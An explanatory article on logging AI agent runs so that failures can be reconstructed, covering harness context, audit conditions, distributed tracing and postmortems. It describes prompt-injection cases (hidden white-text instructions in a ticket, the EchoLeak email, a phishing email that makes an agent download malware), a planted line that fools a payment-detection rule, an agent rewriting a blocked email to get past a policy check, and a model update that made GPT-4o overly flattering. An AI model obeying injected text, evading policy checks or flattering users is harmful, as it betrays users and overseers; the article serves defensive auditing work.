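# Recording AI agents so that their failures can be reconstructed

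## Why is it hard to establish afterwards what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. Some of the text the model produces requests actions, such as searching a folder, running a command or paying an invoice. The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which makes another request or gives a final answer. Companies use agents to change program code, deal with customers and draft legal documents, and the agents' actions can have lasting effects outside the conversation, such as deleted files.

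When such an action turns out to be a mistake or a crime, somebody has to reconstruct what happened, which means establishing from whatever records the system kept what the agent saw, did and caused, and in what order. Investigators have long done this for ordinary computer systems. Many of their methods also apply to agents, but some do not, because of the way the loop works.

### The agent loop

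*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent as a model and a harness working together on a task. The model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The harness is the software around the model, and it determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when the run stops.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request, for instance to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The harness precedes this request with general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions (which Codex gathers from several files) and a note of the current folder. The context is everything the model receives for one response. Codex sends its part of the context to OpenAI's server,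 which orders the opening parts and adds its own system message.

The server converts the text into tokens, numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, often a word or part of one. The model generates new tokens from these one at a time, and the server converts them back into text. Every model has a limit on the total number of input and output tokens in one call. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request, with arguments, for the harness to do something the model cannot do itself, such as open a file. The harness executes the request, appends it and its result to the context, and sends the whole context back, so each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

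Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates its harness with a request to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It then asks to read two files. Next it asks to make an edit and rerun the tests, which all pass, and finally it writes a message saying so. The trajectory is the ordered record of such a run, with the model's inputs, reasoning, outputs, tool calls and tool results. This one is short, with only four model responses. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, say that agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, mention runs with thousands of steps.

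Many agents also have a memory store, which holds data that the agent writes in one session and can read in a later one. It may be just a folder of text files, some of which the harness copies into the context at the start of each session. An agent may also start sub-agents, which are other agents that each do part of the job. In Anthropic's harness, a sub-agent returns only its final response, so the steps it took to reach that response never enter the context of the agent that started it.

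Web pages, emails and files enter an agent's context along with the user's instructions, and they can contain instructions too. Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that the model obeys as if it came from the user. Codex labels each item in the context with a role, but the label only indicates how much weight the item should have, and a model can get the weighting wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose text leads a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. The cause of an action may therefore be a sentence on a web page that has since changed.

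### What an ordinary program log leaves out

If a payroll program skips an employee, its log may record only the time and the employee's number. That is often enough, because the source code is still there a week later, and an engineer can open it and find the condition that led to the skip. Huo and colleagues' assumption that traditional software produces the same output from the same input is too strong for programs that depend on the clock or on the timing of parallel processes, but even then the code sets out every branch the program can take.

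The code of a harness is much less help in explaining what an agent did. It runs, in a loop, whichever permitted tool the model requests, and each request depends on the context that the harness assembled for that call. A log may accurately record that the agent ran a delete command at 14:02, but an engineer can't learn why from the code, because it contains no rule about when to delete a folder.

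Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what evidence an agent's actions leave on disk. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that takes orders through messaging apps, on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies. When asked for a reminder, the agent could either create a scheduled job or edit a file of periodic chores, depending on the context. An examiner who checked only the scheduled jobs would find nothing in the second case and might conclude that the agent had ignored the request.

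Gruber and Hilgert trace the variation between runs to several sources. The model samples its output, so the same context can lead to different tool calls. The context also differs from run to run because memory and workspace files change, and outside services reply differently at different times. Even when they held fixed every variable they could control, they could not get OpenClaw to behave identically twice. Configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts were the same each time, so part of the evidence is as consistent as in any other program.

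The missing context is the greater difficulty. OpenClaw keeps a detailed transcript of messages, tool calls and results, but it does not permanently store the context it assembled for the model. An examiner has to approximate that context from the transcript and the current memory and instruction files, which the user may have edited by hand since the incident. OpenClaw also does not explicitly log which capabilities the agent had. These observations cover only one early 2026 version of OpenClaw on one operating system. A harness could store every request in full, but the agent works equally well without that record, so it exists only if someone decided to keep it.

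Sometimes no single party has an agent's whole context, so none can record all of it. Kirgis and colleagues, who study logs from agent tests, find the context spread across the test, the harness and the company that provides the model, which makes it laborious to work out exactly what the agent saw. In Codex, for example, the system message sits on OpenAI's server. The context can also change during a conversation. Bolin notes that outside tool servers can change the tools they offer, and when the history nears the input limit, the harness replaces it with something shorter.

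*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A log may record the time, duration, token count and status of every call but omit the text that went in or came out. Failures are also hard to trace because the cause may come long before the effect. A conventional program often stops with an error at the point where it fails, but Huo and colleagues observe that an agent can fail silently. It may misread an instruction at its first step, carry on, and deliver a wrong result dozens of steps later. An investigator who reads only the last lines before the damage may then miss the original mistake.

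### What happened, why, and on whose authority

To explain an agent's action, investigators need to establish what happened, why, and on whose authority. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, adds the question of which policy applied, and notes that after a failure an investigator can recover the fact that the agent acted but may be unable to recover the authorisation or the reasoning. These questions require different evidence, so an investigator can answer one well and get another wrong.

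Establishing what an agent did means finding out which commands it ran, what effects they had and in what order everything happened. Gruber and Hilgert treat this as a separate stage that should produce a factual timeline without trying to explain the events. The agent's own account is not enough to establish this, because it is only more model output. Anthropic's example run ends with a message that the bug is gone and all three tests pass, but the evidence for the passing tests is the result that the test program returned one step earlier.

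To establish why an agent acted as it did, an investigator has to examine its context, because the same outcome can have different causes. An agent that repairs a bug may have worked out the fault or, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, copied the finished repair from the project's version history. A list of the information the agent could have looked up is not enough, since a policy manual that the agent never opened does not explain what it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording which passages actually entered the context.

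A failure also tends to have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates factors in the system's design, factors in the situation, and the agent's own errors in handling the task. If an agent emails out private data after reading a hostile web page, both the page and the lack of a filter in the harness are causes, and the people who can address one may have no power over the other.

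The model's reasoning, the intermediate text it produces before it acts, may help explain what an agent did, but it is often missing from the record. Solozobov compared example traces from the tools of six vendors and found that missing reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the vendor. This was a small pilot, with one demonstration trace per vendor and one person classifying them, so it cannot show how common the gap is in real use. Gruber and Hilgert argue that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation, because the model's choice is partly a matter of chance.

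A tidy log can be most misleading about whose authority an agent was acting on. The Australian guidance describes an imaginary company whose procurement agent has broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log records these actions accurately, but each entry shows a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do, which misleads investigators about who was behind them. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted party that an outsider manipulates into using its powers on the outsider's behalf.

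Even without a break-in, an agent can have permission to do something that the person instructing it has no authority to order. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an employee asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the access rights to delete the logs and does so, although the employee is not in the group entitled to order it. A record of the agent's permissions would not reveal the problem. The investigator needs to know who made the request and what that person had the right to ask for, which is why *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a delegation chain, a list of the parties on whose behalf the agent acts. In its worked example, the chain includes an automatic trigger, which shows that an agent's instructions need not come directly from a person.

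An agent's action can fall anywhere between following an explicit order and acting unprompted. Gruber and Hilgert propose that the examiner classify each action as directly instructed by the user, as the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, as the agent's own initiative, or as indeterminate. An examiner without the context will often have to choose "indeterminate".

People need to know different things after an AI agent fails. The engineer who maintains the agent mostly wants to know why it failed, so they can fix it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, gives the engineer's complaint as "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." Security responders need to know quickly what an intruder reached and whether anyone unauthorized still has the agent's credentials. A customer who has lost money or data wants to know what happened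 to it and who is accountable. Outside investigators, such as regulators, may need all of this information and usually have to ask for the records.

People trying to find out what an agent did mostly don't hold the records. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers (the companies that build agents and those that put them to use) may hold system information and recorded reasoning that users can't access. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they generally lack the logs needed to determine a cause. Developers have little incentive to share some of their findings, and their logs contain private information about users, which is a legitimate reason to limit access. The customer with the strongest interest in the answer may therefore have little evidence beyond the chat and their own bank statement.

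### Reconstruction and replay

The engineer's complaint in *NovaFabric* is about replay, which means running the agent again from recorded inputs to see whether it behaves the same way. Reconstruction instead produces an account of one past run. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Ezell and colleagues write of "reconstructing or re-simulating" incidents, and they list the exact model version, the random seeds and the temperature (a setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of each token) among the things needed for reconstruction. An investigator needs the seeds to run the agent again, but establishing that it sent an email on Tuesday requires the record of the email.

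Reconstruction and replay can prove different things. If an agent deleted a database and ten replays leave the database alone, the original deletion still happened. If all ten replays delete it, the investigator has learned that the recorded inputs are enough to cause the deletion, but not which part of them did. To find out, the investigator can change one thing, for instance by removing a suspicious email from the context, and compare the results over many runs. Replay is most useful for testing explanations that reconstruction has suggested.

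Rerunning an agent is also hard to arrange. *NovaFabric* notes that providers change their models without notice, and an outside service may give a different reply the second time. Tool calls can be dangerous to repeat, because an agent that paid an invoice the first time will pay it again unless the harness cuts it off from the payment system and returns the recorded result instead. Huo and colleagues add that anyone who wants to reproduce a failure must control, replay or at least have logged the run's random elements, and that current testing frameworks give limited support for this.

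Replay depends on reconstruction because it starts from the recorded inputs, though reconstruction doesn't require replay. An engineer who has lost the context can still type yesterday's request again, but OpenClaw may create a scheduled job this time when yesterday it edited a file. The engineer then can't tell whether the model's sampling or a changed context caused the difference.

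## Which records does a reconstruction need?

A record helps an investigator if it could rule out an explanation that otherwise fits the facts. Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle support tickets. A customer bought ten chairs at 90 euros each, returned one, and asked for a refund in a ticket. The agent read the ticket, found the order summary in the shop's files, loaded its own notes on refunds and called a refund tool, which passes requests to an outside payment company. The customer should have received 90 euros but received 900. The payment company lists one refund of 900 euros at 14:02, made with the shop's key (a secret string that a program presents to show it may use a service). The shop's own log has a single entry for 14:02, which gives only the refund tool's name.

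### Six explanations for the same refund

The order summary may have correctly listed 90 euros as the price of a chair and 900 euros as the total, and the model may have taken the price from the wrong line. Alternatively, an employee may have typed 900 into the price column, and the model read it correctly. To distinguish these cases, the log must include the passage that the harness copied into the context. The file's name alone would not be enough, since someone may have corrected the file afterwards.

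The ticket may have contained a prompt injection, perhaps a line of white text on a white background claiming that shop policy requires a refund of the whole order. An employee who opens the ticket in a browser would not see the line, but the model would receive it like any other text. An investigator can rule this out by checking that the text the model received contains no such line.

The tool's units may have changed. Suppose the payment company used to count refunds in store credits, ten to the euro, and then switched to euros. If the harness still supplied the old tool definition, the model correctly asked for 900 credits, or 90 euros, and the company paid out 900 euros. The tool definition in that request rules this out if it already gave the unit as euros.

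An old memory note may have misled the agent. After a botched delivery in the spring, it might have saved a note to refund this customer's orders in full. If the memory store held no such note at 14:02, investigators can rule this out. The store's contents today are weak evidence, because the agent may have rewritten or deleted the note since.

Finally, the agent may not have made the refund. Its call may have failed, and the finance department's script for bulk refunds may have issued it instead. Both programs use the same key, so the key can't show which one made the refund. The payment company's entry for the refund rules out the script if it includes the identifier that the harness attached to the agent's call.

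These records are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. An injected line in the ticket does not prove that the model obeyed it, because the model might have misread the summary anyway. Misreading is especially hard to confirm, since an investigator mostly infers it by eliminating everything else. Elimination is also limited to what was recorded. Even if the ticket is clean, the injection could have been in a file that was not recorded.

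### Twelve kinds of record

An investigator might also ask whether a supervisor had agreed to the refund and whether the shop had recently changed AI models. A full investigation would draw on twelve kinds of record.

| Record | What it settles | What stays ambiguous without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context (the exact input for each model response) | Everything the model had to go on when it requested the refund | Whether some text that nobody thought to check led to the request |
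| Retrieved documents (the passages, their source and version) | What price the order summary contained at 14:02 | Whether the model misread the summary or copied a mistake from it |
| Tool definitions | The unit in which the model had to state the amount | Whether "900" meant euros or credits |
| Tool inputs and outputs | What the agent requested and what the payment company replied | Whether the error arose before the request or after it |
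| Memory state | Which notes existed at the time, and when the agent wrote them | Whether a note that has since changed misled the agent |
| Recorded reasoning | Which figure the model cited for the amount, though this may not be what decided it | Whether the model overlooked the price or mistook the total for it |
| Model and settings | Which version ran, and how much chance entered its choices | Whether the error began with a model update |
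| Approvals | Who agreed to which amount, when, and for how many uses | Whether a supervisor had allowed 900 euros |
| Identity | Which agent acted, and at whose request | Whether a customer, an employee or an automatic trigger started the job |
| Credential | Which key the payment company accepted, and what it permitted | Which programs could have made the refund |
| Side effect | What changed in the payment company's books | Whether the money moved once, twice or not at all |
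| Time | The order of events across both companies' systems | Whether the approval or the memory note came before the refund |

Storing the exact context preserves the retrieved passages, tool definitions and loaded notes as the model received them. It does not preserve the origin of each passage, the notes the agent could have loaded but did not, or anything that happened after the model's last response.

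### Matching records to causes

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes single-incident causal analysis, which reconstructs one event, from the search for patterns across many. It describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. One of its examples is a 2024 study by Mylius that used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. A report is enough to generate candidate causes, as the six explanations for the refund show, but choosing between them requires records.

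Ezell and colleagues link the two and divide each of their three groups of causes further. System factors are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are the agent's own and can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. In the refund example, the model might have overlooked the price of a chair, mistaken the total for the price, decided to return everything to please the customer, or settled on 90 and written 900. They use these labels for observable flaws and do not mean to imply a human-like mind. Recorded reasoning would be the main way to tell these errors apart, but they warn that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced its action.

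They then sort the information an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information, and mark which groups of causes each item can help test. User prompts and outside information can help test contextual factors, and logs of the harness's components can help test system factors. Recorded reasoning, the model's outputs, and metadata such as times and identifiers can help test all three groups.

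Ezell and colleagues say that an incident report can contain redacted logs, but that companies should by default store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters, in case an investigator asks for them. They also recommend recording how the agent gained access to each tool (with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself) and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For the refund, that state would include what the customer had already received before 14:02, which the payment company's entry for a single refund would not show.

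Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their test case. This vulnerability, since fixed, was found by researchers in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could name a candidate cause in each of their groups from the public advisories. The harness did not filter the malicious input or the harmful output, the mailbox contained the email, and the model either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them and complied anyway. The public information does not show which of these two things the model did. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts and the recorded reasoning.

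The scheme includes the history of changes to the system, which no record of a single run can supply. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company hypothesized that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause this. If a similar update had made the shop's agent too generous, the logs from 14:02 would show the generosity but not its cause. However, Ezell and colleagues' table has no row for approvals and no separate row for the agent's memory. A supervisor's approval of a 900-euro refund could be the most important fact in the case, but the scheme gives a company no specific reason to keep a record of it.

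### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach. That verdict consists of an action, the circumstances in which it happened, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and a guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each part requires one condition, and all five conditions must hold.

The condition for the action, action recoverability, has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields preserved for those actions. Suppose the furniture shop's log had an entry for every tool call, with the tool's name and the time but not the arguments or the result. If a reconstruction needs exactly those four fields, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 50%, and the log doesn't show how much money the agent asked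 for.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, including retries, fallbacks and approvals. Nian and colleagues imagine a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. A log with only the final email would not show whether the agent had worked normally or found a way around the policy. The researchers measure both the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity missing, because a log that covers 90% of the phases may lack one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that their measure cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one the system failed to record. If a log contains no approval, an investigator can't conclude that nobody gave one unless the log marks the beginning and end of each phase.

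A finding of compliance depends on policy checkability, and a check can have three outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable. If a policy depends on a field that is missing from every step that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this from their definitions and say themselves that it is not a deep result. For example, a shop that requires approval for refunds above 100 euros, but has no field for approvals in its log, can never establish from that log whether its agent kept the rule. The result covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, so it does not apply to a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

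Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain from the person who made the request, through any agents and tools, to the service that acted. Evidence integrity requires protecting the records against later changes, and is rated on a scale from no protection to digital signatures. A run counts as auditable if it reaches the deployer's chosen threshold on every main measure. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

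These conditions cover approvals, identity and time more fully than the twelve records, where Ezell and colleagues treat them lightly or leave them out. They cover causes less well. A refund above the shop's limit is a violation whether the model misread the summary or followed an old memory note, so the verdict doesn't show which happened. A log could probably satisfy all five conditions and still leave several of the six explanations possible.

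Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of measurements:

- Their program Agent Audit, which scans source code without running it, produced 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept the model's text without checking it. These are security flaws, which the authors use as indirect evidence that the projects could not produce trustworthy records. Some may be false alarms, since only 134 fell into the highest confidence tier. A later version of the program produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, and its automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them.
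- Their firewall Aegis intercepts each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, against the 1 to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It captured the program that immediately made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.
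- For cases where the logs are gone, they tested a method that embeds a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of tokens. An auditor with the key can use it to work out which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. It works only if the pattern was there from the start, and it cannot recover a missing approval.

The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of any one system. The firewall result is the most useful for deciding what to record, because it suggests that a signed entry for every tool call adds very little time.

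### Missing approvals and timestamps

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of existing agent trajectories that found approvals rare and timestamps entirely absent. In that study, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked runs that other researchers had already recorded. They describe this as replaying trajectories, but they did not run any agent again. They used MonPoly, a program that tests a sequence of events against rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval".

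The runs came from three collections for testing agent security. AgentDojo contains prompt-injection attacks, STAC contains chains of individually harmless tool calls that end in a harmful one, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in 6 of 483 STAC chains, 2 of 571 R-Judge records and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs. All three collections recorded the order of the calls, but none had real timestamps.

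Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. They couldn't test the rules properly because AgentDojo had no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky kind. The rules caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users move money all the time, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks and flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

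The approvals were missing mainly because nobody had a chance to give them. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone, so better recording would not have helped. As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 trajectories from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask the user before it changes anything, and 52.5% contained the user's permission before the change. They conclude that approvals are scarce in attack collections, not in agent records in general. Shah and Kathrotia cite the shortage as evidence about current traces as a whole, which is more than it supports. Neither paper includes a count of approvals in the logs of working businesses.

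The study also shows why an investigator needs the source of a value as well as the value. In two of the AgentDojo banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the account number it pays comes from the transaction lookup. In the attacked run, the number appears only in the text of an email. An investigator who sees only the final call cannot distinguish the two runs. A rule that flagged only payments to accounts missing from earlier account data cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70%.

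An attacker could defeat this rule, however, by planting one line that looked like an account entry, which cleared 94% of the payments the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a number only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. Tool inputs and outputs are therefore much more useful if the record links each result to its call.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and level of trust in the source. These are different from the twelve records for the refund. An auditor could use them to check whether the agent had permission to pay 900 euros. They would be less useful for explaining why it chose that amount, because they omit the tool definitions, the memory store, and the model's settings and reasoning.

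Shah and Kathrotia measured how missing records affect the search for a fault's origin. They built software that logs each movement of information between an agent's context, its history, its memory and the outside world, and tested it on 240 runs, half with a planted fault. With complete records, their method found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. With only a log of tool calls, it did so in 16.7%. The figure was 48.3% without the identifiers and labels that trace each piece of text to its source, 65% without the details of authorisation and of restored state, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after the harness shortened or rewrote it.

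Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the record format, and their format specifically covers some of those faults, such as reusing an old approval after the system has gone back to an earlier state. The percentages therefore indicate which records matter for the kinds of faults they chose, and a shop whose agent mostly misreads order summaries might get a different ranking.

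## What does agent logging take from distributed tracing and site reliability engineering?

An investigator can tell the agent's refund from one made by the finance department's script if the payment company's entry includes the identifier of the agent's tool call. Engineers who run large websites had a similar problem long before they had agents, because one search can set off work on thousands of machines. They solved it with distributed tracing, which gives each request an identifier and passes it to every machine that works on the request. Many tools that record agents build on this method. The procedures for investigating a failure come largely from site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping its services running.

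### How an identifier follows a request

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tracing system that Google had by then used for over two years. Its main example is a web search. One server receives the query and passes it to hundreds of others that each search part of the index, while other services check the spelling or pick advertisements. An engineer who sees that the search was slow may not know which services took part.

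Dapper assigns the request a trace identifier, a random 64-bit number. A trace is the record of everything done for that request, and it consists of spans, each of which covers one timed operation. A span has a name, a start and end time, an identifier of its own and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. The first span has no parent. In the furniture shop, with short numbers in place of real identifiers, a trace of the refund might include these spans:

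| Operation | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's harness handles the ticket | 1 | none |
| Model responds with a request for a refund | 2 | 1 |
| Harness runs the refund tool | 3 | 1 |
| Payment company processes the refund | 4 | 3 |

All four records would share one trace identifier, so an investigator could collect them from both companies' logs and use the parent column to rebuild the tree. A refund from the finance department's script would have a different trace identifier.

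This works only if the identifiers are passed along with the work. Inside a program, Dapper keeps them in a small record attached to the thread handling the request. If the program postpones a task, the task keeps the identifiers of the work that created it. When one program calls another, Google's shared library for such calls adds the identifiers to the message. Because nearly all of Google's programs used the same libraries, programmers had to pass the identifiers along by hand in only 73 of thousands of applications.

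Clocks on different machines differ. Dapper's analysis tools allow for this by using the caller's timestamps as limits, since the server must do its work after the caller sends the request and before the caller receives the response. In the same way, an investigator could place the payment company's refund inside the shop's tool call, even if the payment company's clock was a minute fast.

Dapper worked inside one company. Commercial tracing tools each had their own way of passing identifiers on, so a trace could break where a request moved between them. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that sets the web's technical rules, defines a common form. The caller adds a line such as this to its web request:

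`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first `00` is the version of the format. The long number identifies the trace, and the shorter one identifies the caller's span. The final `01` means that the caller may have recorded the request. A service that records its own span keeps the long number, replaces the shorter one with its own span's identifier and sends the line with any calls it makes. If a service records nothing, it can pass the line on unchanged.

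The line has no field for who asked for the refund or whether they were entitled to it. W3C also treats the final digits as a recommendation, partly because a caller might abuse them, so the shop cannot require the payment company to record anything.

### What sampling throws away

Google traced only a sample of requests. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request on a web-search cluster, the average response took 16.3% longer. When they traced one request in 16, the slowdown was 2.12%, within the measurement error. The first version of the tracing system that Google used in production recorded an average of one request in 1,024.

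A sample this small is adequate for studying speed, because slowness affects many requests and engineers want to know what is typical. *Sampling*, a guide from the open-source tracing project OpenTelemetry, notes that 1% of the traces in a busy system can often represent the other 99% very accurately. Sigelman and colleagues similarly argue that a notable pattern that appears once in a high-traffic service will appear thousands of times.

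If each occurrence of a rare event has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being sampled, independently of the others, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *n* occurrences is 1 − (1023/1024)ⁿ.

| Occurrences | Chance of at least one trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.3% |
| 710 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.2% |

If a system traces one request in 1,000, a fault that slows 5,000 searches will almost certainly leave a trace, and probably about five, but a failure that happens once has a 99.9% chance of leaving none. The odds at Google were worse, because the collection system discarded further traces to keep the central store from overloading.

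Sigelman and colleagues recognised that sampling could miss important events in services with little traffic, and Google was moving to a scheme that raised the sampling rate for those services. They say a service with dozens of requests per second can handle tracing all of them. An agent that handles 200 tickets a day has far less traffic than that, and sampling 1 in 1,024 would keep about one ticket every five days. OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default, according to *OpenTelemetry Sampling* by the tracing company Uptrace, so sampling has to be a deliberate choice.

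The usual method is head sampling, in which the software decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace. It normally calculates this decision from the trace identifier so that every service makes the same one. If two services each kept one request in 1,024 at random, they would both keep the same request only about once in a million. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends a variant in which later services follow the first one's decision. This prevents broken traces, but a web server could then discard the record of an agent's run when the ticket arrived, before the agent had done anything.

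Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after all or most of its spans are complete, so the operator can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. OpenTelemetry warns that this is harder to run, because the sampler has to store large amounts of data while it waits. Tail sampling seems better for investigators, but it only helps if something in the spans matches a rule. The 900-euro refund produced no error and took no longer than any other. A rule to keep all refunds above 100 euros would have saved its trace, if somebody at the shop had anticipated this kind of mistake.

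### Timelines and causes

After a serious failure, site reliability engineers write a postmortem that records what happened, the damage, the response, the causes and the work that should prevent a repeat. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, recommends deciding in advance which events require one, including any loss of data. Senior engineers review the draft and ask, among other things, whether the team collected the key data. For an agent, someone has to ask that before the incident, while the harness can still store the context.

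Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. Its timeline has more than thirty entries, from the news of a newly discovered sonnet at 14:51 to the end of the incident at 16:30. The entries include the responders' mistakes, such as a calculation that was wrong by a factor of about ten. Responders start the timeline during the incident, in a shared document like Google's *Example Incident State Document*, so they don't have to rely on memory later.

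*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) reports that the steps people take during an incident end up scattered across chat messages, notes and typed commands, and that rebuilding the sequence by hand is slow and often leaves gaps. Google now uses a language model to assemble the timeline. An agent's timeline should be easier to build, because the harness runs every tool call and can record when each one happened.

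In the invented outage, an engineer finds evidence in the logs at 15:18 that the servers ran out of file descriptors, which programs need to open files. She then confirms in the code that every search for an unknown word uses some up without releasing them. Someone investigating an agent's failure may find a similar clue in its log but can't confirm it in the harness's code, so they have to rely on replay.

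Reviewers in Google's blameless postmortems assume that everyone had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask why that information was incomplete or wrong. Google does this because people who expect punishment hide problems. Asking why the information was wrong suits an agent well, because the answer lies in its context. The leniency matters for the people around the agent, such as the employee who may have typed 900 into the price column. But a customer or a regulator may need to know who was responsible, which a blameless review does not try to settle. The assumption of good faith also fails if an attacker planted a line in the ticket.

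*Postmortem Culture*, in Google's follow-up workbook, describes a real outage. Automation for retiring servers wiped one rack and then failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again. This time its list of machines was empty, which the software treated as having no filter, and within minutes it erased the disks of all such machines worldwide. The workbook contrasts a bad review, which blames one engineer and proposes making people less error-prone, with a good one, which proposes limiting how many servers a single operation can affect. When a similar incident happened three years later, changes made after the first one greatly reduced the damage.

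Google engineers argued in a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, that such an outage has several causes and that choosing one as the root cause is subjective. An account of the outage could begin when the servers went offline, when a programmer introduced the bug or when Google first automated the maintenance. The engineers also describe a 2021 outage that began when a program received wrong figures for how much computing capacity a critical service used. The program calculated a lower allowance, as it was designed to do for a service that used little. Google delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody was notified, and the outage followed when the reduction took effect. Logs from the day of the outage would have missed most of this. Similarly, an old note in the memory of the shop's agent can be harmless until a particular customer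 returns a chair.

Companies can also compile statistics from their postmortems. According to Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, new software versions triggered 37% of outages in a sample of thousands from 2010 to 2017, and configuration changes triggered another 31%. Asking what the company recently changed is therefore a good way to start investigating an outage. When an agent fails, the relevant change may be an email that arrived that morning, which wouldn't appear in a list of software releases.

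### Where agents differ from web requests

A span typically has a status as well as a duration. The status of the 900-euro refund would be "success", which would be accurate because the payment company did exactly what the tool call requested. The shop might learn of its mistake from an accountant a month later. Site reliability engineers know this kind of failure. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a response with a success code and the wrong content as an error, and says that only tests of the whole system can detect it. Google has since built Detectr, which groups complaints from social media, customer support and forums. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say engineers learned of many outages mainly through it.

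A trace may be gone by the time someone investigates a failure, and even a surviving trace may cover too little. Sigelman and colleagues designed Dapper for requests that a user is waiting on, and note that traces of long background jobs need to cover some other unit of work. An agent that works for three days raises the same question of what one trace should cover. If every user message starts a new trace, a misreading on Monday and the deletion it caused on Wednesday are in different traces. If one trace covers the whole job, a tail sampler has to hold its spans for three days or decide whether to keep them before the job ends. Short traces that share a job identifier would avoid both problems.

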